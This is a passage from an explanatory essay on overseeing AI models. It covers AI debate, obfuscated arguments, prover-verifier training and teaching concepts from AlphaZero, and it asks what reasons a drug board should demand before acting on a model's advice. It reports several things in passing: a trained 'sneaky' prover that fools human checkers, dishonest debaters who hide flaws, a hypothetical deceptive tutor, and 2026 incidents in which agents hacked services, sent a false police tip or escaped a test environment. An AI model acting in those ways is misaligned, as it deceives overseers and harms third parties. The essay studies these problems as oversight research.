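there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

where Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, Bob chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, and H = 1 means that the judge accepts Alice's answer. If both sides play perfectly and the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With one model and no opponent, the judge can settle only problems whose answers come with evidence she can quickly check herself, a class called NP that most computer scientists believe is much smaller. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited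 computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake.

The judge still has to share some background with the debaters. In the prime example, she has to know what a prime is and see that a wrong total must have a wrong part. If she couldn't see the second point, Bob couldn't help by adding it as another premise, as Carroll's Tortoise showed. But she doesn't always need to understand the concepts in the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute in advanced algebra that comes down to whether a claim about "functors" follows from three others that both sides accept. A judge who has never heard of functors may be able to see that the claim follows.

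This helps only when the dispute depends on the form of the argument. The drug board's dispute might instead depend on whether a particular patient showed the model's pattern, and then the members couldn't resolve it this way. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people often use complex concepts in ways nobody can formalise, and that a debater might be unable to convince the judge that an unfamiliar method is sound. They also note that the debaters may agree on a premise the judge rejects. If the cardiologist distrusts the model's correction for chance, the opposing model could win by attacking that correction, even if both models had good evidence that it works.

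Sam Bowman, an AI safety researcher, describes a more ambitious aim in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He hopes that every answer people rely on will rest on something a person fully understood, with little deference to the model. A judge who has checked that 561 isn't prime knows Alice was wrong. But if Alice says 168 and Bob fails to refute her, the judge has checked only a tiny part of the count and accepts the rest because she expects Bob would have found a mistake.

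### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Bob might know there's a mistake and still be unable to find it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that it isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but can't reliably say which, because if he could, he could factor the number.

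Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater could probably explain why factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But they ran physics debates with human debaters and judges, and found they could construct arguments of this kind for every question they studied. The dishonest debater keeps adding plausible claims that may or may not be true. After enough of these, at least one is probably false, but neither debater knows which.

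Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has only a 2% chance of finding it. Otherwise, every step she checks will be correct, so her checks won't distinguish the argument from a sound one of the same length.

This is a particular problem when experts rely on concepts that the judge lacks. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they couldn't, in any reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The experts' concepts shorten the reasoning, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. A cardiologist might see in a moment that a heart tracing shows danger but need a thousand steps to prove it to the board's lawyer. If the proof contained a mistake, she might not be able to find it herself.

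### Betting on the weak step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol that lets an honest debater win with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this requirement by giving the models different jobs. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few claims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each claim. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that claim down further. At the end, a person judges a simple claim. Alice gains when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

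Suppose Alice's argument for a false conclusion has four claims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. In ordinary debate, Bob has a one in four chance of challenging the false claim. If Alice hides the flaw this way for five rounds, his chance of picking the false claim every time is one in 1,024. In the new protocol, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and give each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice bets that 75% is too low for the claim she picks, she gains 0.25 in three cases out of four and loses 0.75 in the other, so on average she gains nothing.

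Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a suitable way to break down the question, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can stop a dishonest prover from gaining much on average. The computing power the estimator needs in their proof includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of claims per round. This factor is 4,096 for four claims but about a billion for ten, so the prover has to introduce only a few claims at a time.

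A suitable breakdown must be stable, meaning that small errors in the claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies of a drug found that it works. Suppose 40 out of 60 did. If 10 of those 40, picked at random, were wrong, there would no longer be a majority. Each of the 40 would have had a 25% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion would be certain to change, so ρ is 4.

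An argument with 100 steps that all have to be correct is much more fragile. If one step picked at random is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 100. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. For a depth of 3, that is 1 in 256 for the drug studies but 1 in 100 million for the 100-step argument, which would be far too small to train a model with.

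If every breakdown the prover can find is unstable, the protocol rejects the argument even if it's correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. But patients would be less safe if the board rejected a correct argument for withdrawing a deadly drug. The board's model might do well if the dip came before heart trouble in 30 of the 40 hospitals, since a few bad sets of records wouldn't matter. It would do badly if its argument depended on every claim in a long chain about kidneys being exactly right.

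The theorem also requires that the honest prover can answer every claim that could come up and that the final human judgement is right, and its guarantee holds on average, not for each question. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. For arguments that depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could use Lean for the mathematical claims and debate for the rest.

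### Missing information and missing skill

Experiments on debate have mostly tested judges who lack information. In one by Irving and colleagues, two programs saw a handwritten digit and a third, the judge, saw only six pixels of it. When the pixels were random, the judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When the two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. The researchers gave the debaters extra information because they had few models that could outthink a person.

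In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), language models debated questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole question but was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate still helped when the judge was missing a text, but on the other tasks it only sometimes did better than letting the judge answer alone.

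A debater can show the judge a passage the judge hasn't read, but this doesn't help a judge who lacks the skill to follow a difficult proof. Debate should therefore help the drug board most if the board lacks data rather than skill. For example, an opposing model could point to records from hospital 17 showing the same dip in patients who never took the painkiller, and the board members could check the records in a few minutes.

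Later results are mixed for judges who bring the wrong assumptions or lack skill. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debate led to more accurate judgements than a conversation with a single AI adviser, but it helped the sceptics less. In Li and colleagues' computer security study, the jury of language models lacked skill and accepted most of the faulty analyses, but it was given no opposing argument, which might have pointed out the mistakes.

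### Answers that people can verify

Developers can also train a single model to write arguments that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned them for wrong solutions that it accepted. During training, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky one's. The method can therefore make honest work easier to check, but the researchers had to know the right answers to assign rewards. They also produced a model that was better at fooling people.

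Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions with AI only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. A program that finds a way out of a maze can draw the path, and anyone can check the path without knowing how the program found it. A list of the factors behind a credit score doesn't let people check the score in this way. Fok and Weld think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever kind of explanation the AI provides. This would explain why explanations in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues made people accept more advice but didn't improve their decisions.

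On this view, the drug board may do better to ask the model for a short computer program that reads a patient's chart and reports whether the pattern is there, rather than for another description of the pattern. The board could run the program on old records from a hospital whose data the model was never given. Suppose it flags 300 of 5,000 patients who took the painkiller, and 24 of those 300 (8%) later had heart trouble, compared with 94 of the other 4,700 (2%). The members would have evidence they could cite, from a test they had specified in advance as their rules require, even if none of them could see the pattern on a chart. They still wouldn't know why the pattern comes before heart trouble, or whether a patient who took potassium supplements was an exception.

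### Questions without an answer key

In each debate experiment, researchers could count a judge's mistakes because they knew the right answers. There is no agreed answer to whether 10,000 patients should put up with more pain to prevent four deaths a year. The debaters might narrow this down to whether one death is worse than a year of severe pain for 2,500 people. The members could understand and answer that question, but if the chair said yes and the cardiologist said no, no one could tell from their answers which was the better judge. Even if the question had a correct answer, the people running the test would disagree about what it was.

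Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept that debate works for telling a picture of a cat from one of a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They ask whether arguments can move people away from mistaken moral sentiments, and suggest testing whether longer debates reduce bias on questions where people's first answers are prone to it. Some biases are easy to recognise, such as the board voting differently depending on which model speaks first. But a board could be consistent and still give too little weight to pain, and an experimenter who called this a bias would be relying on a view about pain that the board might reject.

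Narrowing the dispute to a single point may also distort a question about values. Irving and colleagues worry that debate follows one line of argument when many judgements require combining several. A board that spent an hour comparing one death with 2,500 people in pain might forget that withdrawing the drug takes the decision away from patients, who could otherwise choose for themselves whether to keep taking it.

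Debate could still help with the facts behind the decision, such as whether withdrawal would prevent four deaths a year or fourteen. Even then, two boards could agree on every fact, follow the arguments without mistakes, and vote differently on the painkiller.

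## Can a model teach overseers the background they lack?

A program that flags the model's pattern would let the drug board test it, but the cardiologist still couldn't recognise the pattern herself. If the model could teach her to, she could discuss individual patients with her colleagues and notice when the program got one wrong. The most direct evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a machine comes from chess.

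### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero system became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

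AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, one for each number in a layer of the network. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position displays the concept. They looked for weights that gave the line of play AlphaZero's search rated best a higher score, at every step, than lines it rated worse. If the plan was to avoid something, they looked for weights that gave the best line a lower score. They also kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, which leaves most of them at zero.

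Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were 5, 2 and 1 in the preferred line and 3, 2 and 4 in a rejected one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would give scores of 5 and 3, so the first number might represent the concept. But weights of 0, 0 and −1 would also put the preferred line ahead. Comparing many steps and several rejected lines rules out most such alternatives.

The researchers searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the results in two ways:

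- **Teachability.** An early version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on a concept's positions, studied some of those positions with the final version's moves as answers. The researchers tested it on the rest. Lessons on a concept helped it more than lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from the network's activity during AlphaZero's games, and again from its activity during human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

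Fewer than 20 in every 1,000 concepts would pass both filters. Some of these might still not be new to people, since grandmasters could know an idea that rarely comes up in their games.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, which differed from player to player. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

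| Grandmaster | Solved before the lessons | Solved after the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen for it. But the pawn's advance had weakened the defence of Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lessons and two afterwards.

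Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If the lessons had done nothing, and each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report a stronger result, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because any whole-number changes that fit these counts imply at least 0.3. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say the lessons may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, which would have helped to test this.

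The study counted an answer as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would have played, so the scores measure how far the players came to agree with AlphaZero. This is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero beats strong opponents under rules it didn't choose. Researchers could also check whether grandmasters win more games after such lessons, though Schut and colleagues didn't. The drug board's model, by contrast, has a record of only twenty earlier warnings, and no one can observe the same patient's year both with and without the painkiller.

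### Words for concepts people lack

Schut and colleagues found it hard to label their chess concepts without oversimplifying them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words for concepts like these. A familiar word encourages people to assume that a model uses it as they would. The phrase "a dip in potassium" had this effect on the cardiologist, who has seen hundreds of harmless dips. If the model called its pattern a "velk", she might be slower to dismiss it, and she could ask whether a patient who takes potassium supplements can have one.

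Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary English may convey a concept as well as a new word would, but they compare relying on such descriptions to having to describe a house every time you want to mention one. They also reject the idea that, as models improve, people and machines will come to share the same concepts, because a model that does things nobody else can do will probably have more concepts that people lack. They admit that having a word for a concept isn't the same as understanding it.

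One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model wrote several responses to each instruction in a set and rated them. The researchers then trained a new word on the difference between its highest-rated and lowest-rated responses, so that the word would stand for Gemma's own idea of a good response. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The responses Gemma rated lowest were often refusals, so the new word had revealed something about its standards. But the effect was modest. Gemma rated the "extremely good" responses 3.8 out of 5 on average and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2, and no person checked whether its ratings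 made sense.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a further test in which researchers asked models to explain their new words. They had trained one word to make a model give incorrect answers. The model's replies to a questionnaire, as summarised by Google's Gemini, correctly described this behaviour, though not every question produced a useful reply for every word. But English already has words for incorrect answers, so this doesn't show that a model could explain a pattern medicine has no name for. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether a person who learned a new word could apply it to new cases, which the cardiologist would need to do.

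### A teacher that adapts to the learner

Been Kim, who worked on both the AlphaZero study and the proposal for new words, has also suggested that models should act more like tutors. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that tracks what its listener knows and where she is confused, and chooses its explanations accordingly. The paper draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. The drug board's model might detect that the cardiologist discounts readings that return to normal on their own. It could show her two charts with the same quick recovery, only one of which has the pattern, and have her look for other differences.

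This is a proposal with hypothetical examples. Kim and colleagues say it depends on a cooperative model and is less suitable for high-stakes situations where the model may be deceptive. A model that knows what the cardiologist finds hard to believe could use that knowledge to persuade her as well as teach her. As one safeguard, they suggest altering the model's internal activity during the conversation and checking whether its explanations fit the changes. A drug board with ordinary commercial access couldn't do this, but auditors working inside the developer might be able to.

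### What a model can put into words

Even a cooperative tutor may be unable to describe what it is trying to teach. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a model can report only a small part of what it processes. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's vocabulary, they identified the internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged over 1,000 texts to find activity that has this effect in general rather than in one sentence. The averages let them list the words a model was poised to say at any moment. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

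The activity behind these lists also seems to matter for reasoning. When the researchers suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and make many inferences automatically, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. Most of what the model represented lay outside this reportable part. Anthropic was studying its own models, though it got outside comments. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that Anthropic's report changed while they were discussing it with the company, partly in response to their questions.

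If the drug board's model detects its pattern through processing it can't report, asking for a better description may only produce a plausible guess, much as Claude described carrying the 1 when it had added two numbers another way. But the board can't use Gurnee and colleagues' basic method to find out whether the model can report the processing, because the method detects only concepts that match a single token. A pattern with no name wouldn't appear on the list even if the model could describe it well in a paragraph.

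The cardiologist may be able to learn the pattern from examples, without a description. Grandmasters seem to have learned this way from AlphaZero, which produces moves rather than sentences. The model could similarly sort charts into those with the pattern and those without, and let her practise until she could do it too. This would work only if a person can learn to weigh a dozen small shifts at once, which nobody can know before she tries.

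### Learning from the party under review

If the model under review teaches overseers the assumptions by which they will judge it, their agreement afterwards may show only that the teaching worked. Suppose the cardiologist practises on 200 charts that the model has labelled, and then agrees with the model about 90 out of 100 new ones. This agreement wouldn't be enough to confirm to the board that the model is right, because an astrologer can also train a student until they agree about nearly every horoscope, whether or not horoscopes predict anything.

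Taken strictly, this objection would rule out a lot of ordinary education. Medical students learn from doctors and later judge other doctors' work. We accept this partly because patient outcomes provide a check that doesn't depend on what the professor believes. The objection also applies to some of the model's lessons more than others. Agreement with the model is the right test of whether the cardiologist can recognise the pattern, since the pattern is the model's own concept, but it doesn't show whether the pattern comes before heart trouble.

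Kim and colleagues propose two ways to test a learner, which separate the two questions. One is to have her predict how the model will classify new examples. If the cardiologist could do this, it would show that she had learned the concept. The other is to see whether the learner gets better at her own task, for example whether a chess player's rating rises. For the drug board, that task is predicting which patients will come to harm.

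The board could give her 1,000 old charts from a hospital whose records the model has never seen, hide what happened to the patients, and ask her to pick the 100 most likely to develop heart trouble. If 30 of the 1,000 did, picking at random would find about 3 of them. If she finds 6 before the lessons, and 15 afterwards in a similar set of charts, she has probably learned something about patients and not just about the model. The charts should predate the model's warning, because doctors who had read it might order more heart tests for patients with the pattern and so find more trouble.

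Practice alone could also have improved her score. To check, a second cardiologist could spend as many hours on charts chosen at random, with the outcomes attached but no labels from the model. If her score also rose from 6 to 15, the board would have no evidence that the pattern had helped.

Lessons can mislead even when every label is correct. In the earlier example, 8% of the patients with the pattern later had heart trouble. If the model chose practice charts in which half of the patients with the pattern later had heart trouble, the cardiologist would learn to recognise the pattern but greatly overestimate the danger. The board can avoid this by picking the practice charts at random and having the model only label them.

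It would also help to have a model from another developer learn from different hospitals' records and teach a different cardiologist. If both cardiologists ended up flagging the same patients, the pattern would be less likely to be a quirk of one model. But models trained on similar text can share a mistake, just as two astrologers from the same school can. The board might learn more by asking the second model to teach the opposing case, that a quick recovery is reassuring, using its own charts, and then comparing which lessons improved people's predictions more.

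If the pattern passed these tests, the board would have more than it got from the program. The cardiologist could point to the pattern on a patient's chart and teach it to colleagues, who could check whether their predictions improved without consulting the model again. But a deceptive model could teach a concept that works for most painkillers and fails for the one it was protecting, so the board would need to test the lessons on each drug it planned to use them for.

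There is no test of this kind if the model teaches the board how to weigh harms. Suppose that after a month of lessons the members agree that four deaths a year outweigh the pain of nearly 10,000 people. They may have come to appreciate something they had overlooked, or the model may have worn them down, and nobody could tell which from patients' charts.

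## What should an oversight body demand before it acts on a model's justification?

The drug board's members eventually have to vote and write down why, however much they have learned from the model. If they withdraw the painkiller, the manufacturer may well sue, and the judges will know less about potassium than the members do. Judges often have to review expert work they couldn't have done themselves, and some of the rules they follow would also help a board decide what to ask of a model.

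### Grounds given at the time

One such rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation et al* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission, a financial regulator, was considering their plans to reorganise it. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company. The Commission found no fraud, but it made the managers give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

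The Court found that those principles didn't forbid the purchases. By then the Commission was arguing, more persuasively, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation so closely that only a strict rule could protect other investors. The Court refused to uphold the order on that ground, without rejecting the argument on its merits, because the Commission hadn't relied on it when it made the order.

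The Commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time citing its own experience and the purposes of the statute. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order, adding that an agency must state its grounds "with such clarity as to be understandable" so that judges don't have to guess. Three justices had complained in 1943 that the Court was only making the Commission use more words. Their complaint has some force, since the managers were no better off four years later. But the second order gave the managers an argument about their control over the reorganisation that they could try to answer.

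The rule is especially useful with a language model, because a model can always produce another argument. Suppose the board cites the dip, and the manufacturer then shows that faulty laboratory equipment caused it. Within a minute the model could generate a new argument based on the painkiller's similarity to a drug the board withdrew ten years ago. That might be a good reason for withdrawal, but nobody weighed it before the vote, so under this rule the board would have to reopen the case. To distinguish the original argument from later ones, the board should save the model's justification before voting, along with the instructions and files the model had.

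Courts are more flexible about other kinds of decision. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that the U.S. Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a ruling even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons for it. In 1943 the Supreme Court explained that returning such a case would waste time, because appeal judges can supply the right legal ground themselves. They can't supply the ground for an agency's decision when Congress has left that judgement to the agency alone.

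By this reasoning, if the cardiologist finds a better reason in the files than the one the model gave, the board can act on hers, because nobody gave the model authority over painkillers. But a court couldn't uphold the board's decision for a reason that the model gave and the board never adopted.

### Contrived grounds

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a reason that looked adequate as stated. The Secretary of Commerce wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and he said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court accepted that he could reasonably have chosen to collect the data this way.

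But the record, which included more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, didn't fit his explanation. He started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why he wanted it and thought his job was to "find the best rationale". Officials approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office before the Secretary contacted the Attorney General. The Justice Department's letter drew heavily on material from the Secretary's staff and advisers, and the department later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. The Court concluded that the only stated reason seemed contrived, and sent the decision back.

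The Court kept this exception narrow. Officials often have unstated political reasons, and judges may not reject a stated reason just because officials also had others. Judges also don't normally look into officials' thinking without strong evidence of bad faith. Justice Thomas and two colleagues still dissented, saying the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. They feared that opponents of any policy could now allege pretext and demand documents.

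The census case mostly supports Babic and colleagues' view that reviewers can assess stated reasons without asking about motives, but the Court wouldn't accept a reason that had so little to do with the decision. A model that settles on withdrawal and then looks for an argument does much the same thing as the policy director. Even so, the board's decision isn't contrived if its members investigate the dip and vote because they find it dangerous. The dip is then their real reason, whatever produced the model's recommendation.

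The board would be in the Secretary's position if it voted for withdrawal because the model is usually right, but cited potassium in its written decision. If members are relying only on the model's track record, they should say so and publish that record. The decision will look weaker, but the manufacturer will be able to challenge the members' actual reason.

Courts are also reluctant to investigate motives partly because doing so intrudes on another branch of government. Testing a model doesn't raise that concern, so the board can run it with and without the remark about the chair's worry, without waiting for evidence of bad faith. These American rules apply to government agencies, so a company's safety board would have to adopt them voluntarily.

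### Explanations for the people affected

European law gives some rights to the person a decision affects. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the credit company had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The printout Lucie got from her bank would therefore fail. An easily understood account that didn't describe what the system did would presumably fail too, because the Court asked for the principles actually applied.

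Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right for people affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly serious effects. Someone who thinks such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act covers systems used for hiring and credit scoring, so April and Lucie could use this right if they lived in the EU. The painkiller's patients probably couldn't, because the board isn't deciding about any of them individually.

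The Act's original timetable would have applied Article 86 from August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for the high-risk systems on the list until December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same classification of systems, so in practice April would probably have to wait until then.

In the Austrian case, the EU Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk is wary of such explanations, which researchers call counterfactual, because they show people what to change without letting them judge whether the system's standards are good. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that gave parents ways to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. Parents would have little choice but to obey, so the explanation would increase the state's power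 over their lives.

In Pamuk's view, a drawback of publishing technical details is that most citizens can't understand them, so the power to evaluate the system passes to AI experts from private companies. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* describes a similar shift in national security agencies, where AI tools move power from lawyers to engineers.

A counterfactual wouldn't help the drug board much either. Suppose the model says it would not have recommended withdrawal if the patients' potassium had recovered by week four. Everyone on the board can understand this, but the cardiologist thinks recovery in week five is just as harmless, and the counterfactual gives her no reason to change her mind.

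### Explaining decisions or justifying systems

Philosophers disagree about how much those in power must explain. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that those who govern with AI must be able to explain how they reach their decisions. Besides achieving good results, they must follow proper procedures and have the authority to use their power. Lazar's publicity requirement is that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those in power meet these conditions. A board that withdrew a dangerous drug after a bribe from a competitor could give a sound justification for the withdrawal and still fail this requirement.

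Lazar holds that an explanation has to give its audience a justified understanding, which depends on what they want to do with it and what they can follow. Feeling that you understand isn't enough, since followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory no doubt feel that they understand American politics. On this account, a model could adequately explain the dip to the cardiologist in words that explained nothing to the patients.

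Lazar is particularly concerned that software concentrates power. American courts use a system called COMPAS to help decide whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that makes it could affect these decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Similarly, if twenty national drug boards bought the same model, its developer could influence all of them with one update.

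Writing about medicine, Michael Da Silva replies that public reason may require only reasons for permitting a system's use. A regulator can supply these by testing whether the system is safe and accurate, even if nobody knows how it reaches each answer. Patients already accept many medicines on this basis. Strictly requiring explanations could also harm patients if the most accurate systems are hard to explain. Da Silva mainly defends lower-risk medical tools, so the argument doesn't automatically extend to a model that recommends taking a drug away from 10,000 people.

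Suppose a regulator tests the drug board's model on 1,000 old cases, and it is right in 920. The model was right in only 65 of the 100 cases that concerned patients with reduced kidney function, compared with 855 of the other 900. If the regulator let boards use the model because of its average accuracy, kidney patients could fairly complain. Da Silva's approach can handle this complaint, because the regulator could test each group separately and restrict the model to the groups where it does well.

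Tests can't resolve April's complaint about the use of her race, however good the system is at picking employees. Lazar's demand therefore seems most convincing when some grounds are forbidden, or when a decision must be made by a particular person or body. Da Silva's reply works best when people agree on what a right answer is and can count how often a system gets it right. The drug board's decision has elements of both, since it depends on a prediction and on a judgement about pain.

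Pamuk proposes asking for a justification of the whole system that the public can understand and that appeals to standards set through politics. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. Pamuk asks whether disclosing the phrases that most influenced the tool's results would be enough. Students could then avoid those phrases, but the public would learn little about why such posts should lead to the loss of a visa or who was responsible for the standard.

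In the drug case, a parliament might decide in advance that a painkiller's yearly risk of death may not exceed 1 in 5,000. This drug's risk, 4 in 10,000 or 1 in 2,500, would be over the limit. The board would still need to check the figure of four deaths, but it wouldn't have to accept the model's opinion about pain. Patients who thought the limit too strict could vote against the legislators who set it.

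### When nobody can read the reasoning

Explanations of particular decisions may become harder to get. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that AI shouldn't become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. They begin with incidents from 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and attacked RubyGems, a software service. Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini escaped from an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies.

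After an incident like the false tip, a log can show what an agent sent and when. Investigators will also want to know whether the agent believed the tip, was trying to complete a test, or meant to mislead the police, since each would need a different remedy. The reasoning trace may be their best evidence, even though traces can leave out important influences. If the next model can do the same work without writing a trace, investigators will have less evidence of why it acted.

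The law can make a manufacturer compensate the victims of a dangerous product without examining how the product reached its decisions. But an overseer also has to decide whether the model can safely run again, which depends on what went wrong. An oversight body could therefore make access to raw traces a condition of approval, and allow a model to do less on its own if its traces become less informative.

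In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power already use them. The developer has the burden of proof, so an overseer who can't follow the argument can say no without finding a mistake in it.

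A safety case is still an argument, and a regulator may lack the background to assess it. It might depend on five independent claims, such as that a monitor would notice an agent trying to leave its test environment. If each claim is 95% likely to be true, there is only a 77% chance that all five are. The regulator should ask what supports each claim, whether outsiders can repeat the tests, and when the claim was last checked, because a claim about one model's traces may not hold for a newer model. If a model helped to write the case, the regulator could pay someone else to argue against it using the same files.

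Requiring a case before acting can be unsafe, because inaction can also cause harm. A developer that can't make its safety case stops a training run and loses time and money. But if the drug board's model can't make a case for withdrawing the painkiller, the drug stays on sale and may kill four people a year.

### When the model is right and can't show it

Suppose the dip is deadly, but the model can't explain how it recognises the pattern, and the board would need two years to test the warning properly. If the board waits, eight people will die. The members can't tell this situation from one in which the model has made a convincing mistake.

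In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants the model to have, Anthropic asks Claude to be trustworthy given the evidence humans have. Even if Claude has good grounds for thinking that people would agree with it if they had its evidence, Anthropic doesn't want it to deceive the people responsible for it or resist their corrections. In the drug case, a model that followed this could argue for withdrawal any number of times, but it couldn't alter the charts to make the dip more obvious or secretly cancel prescriptions.

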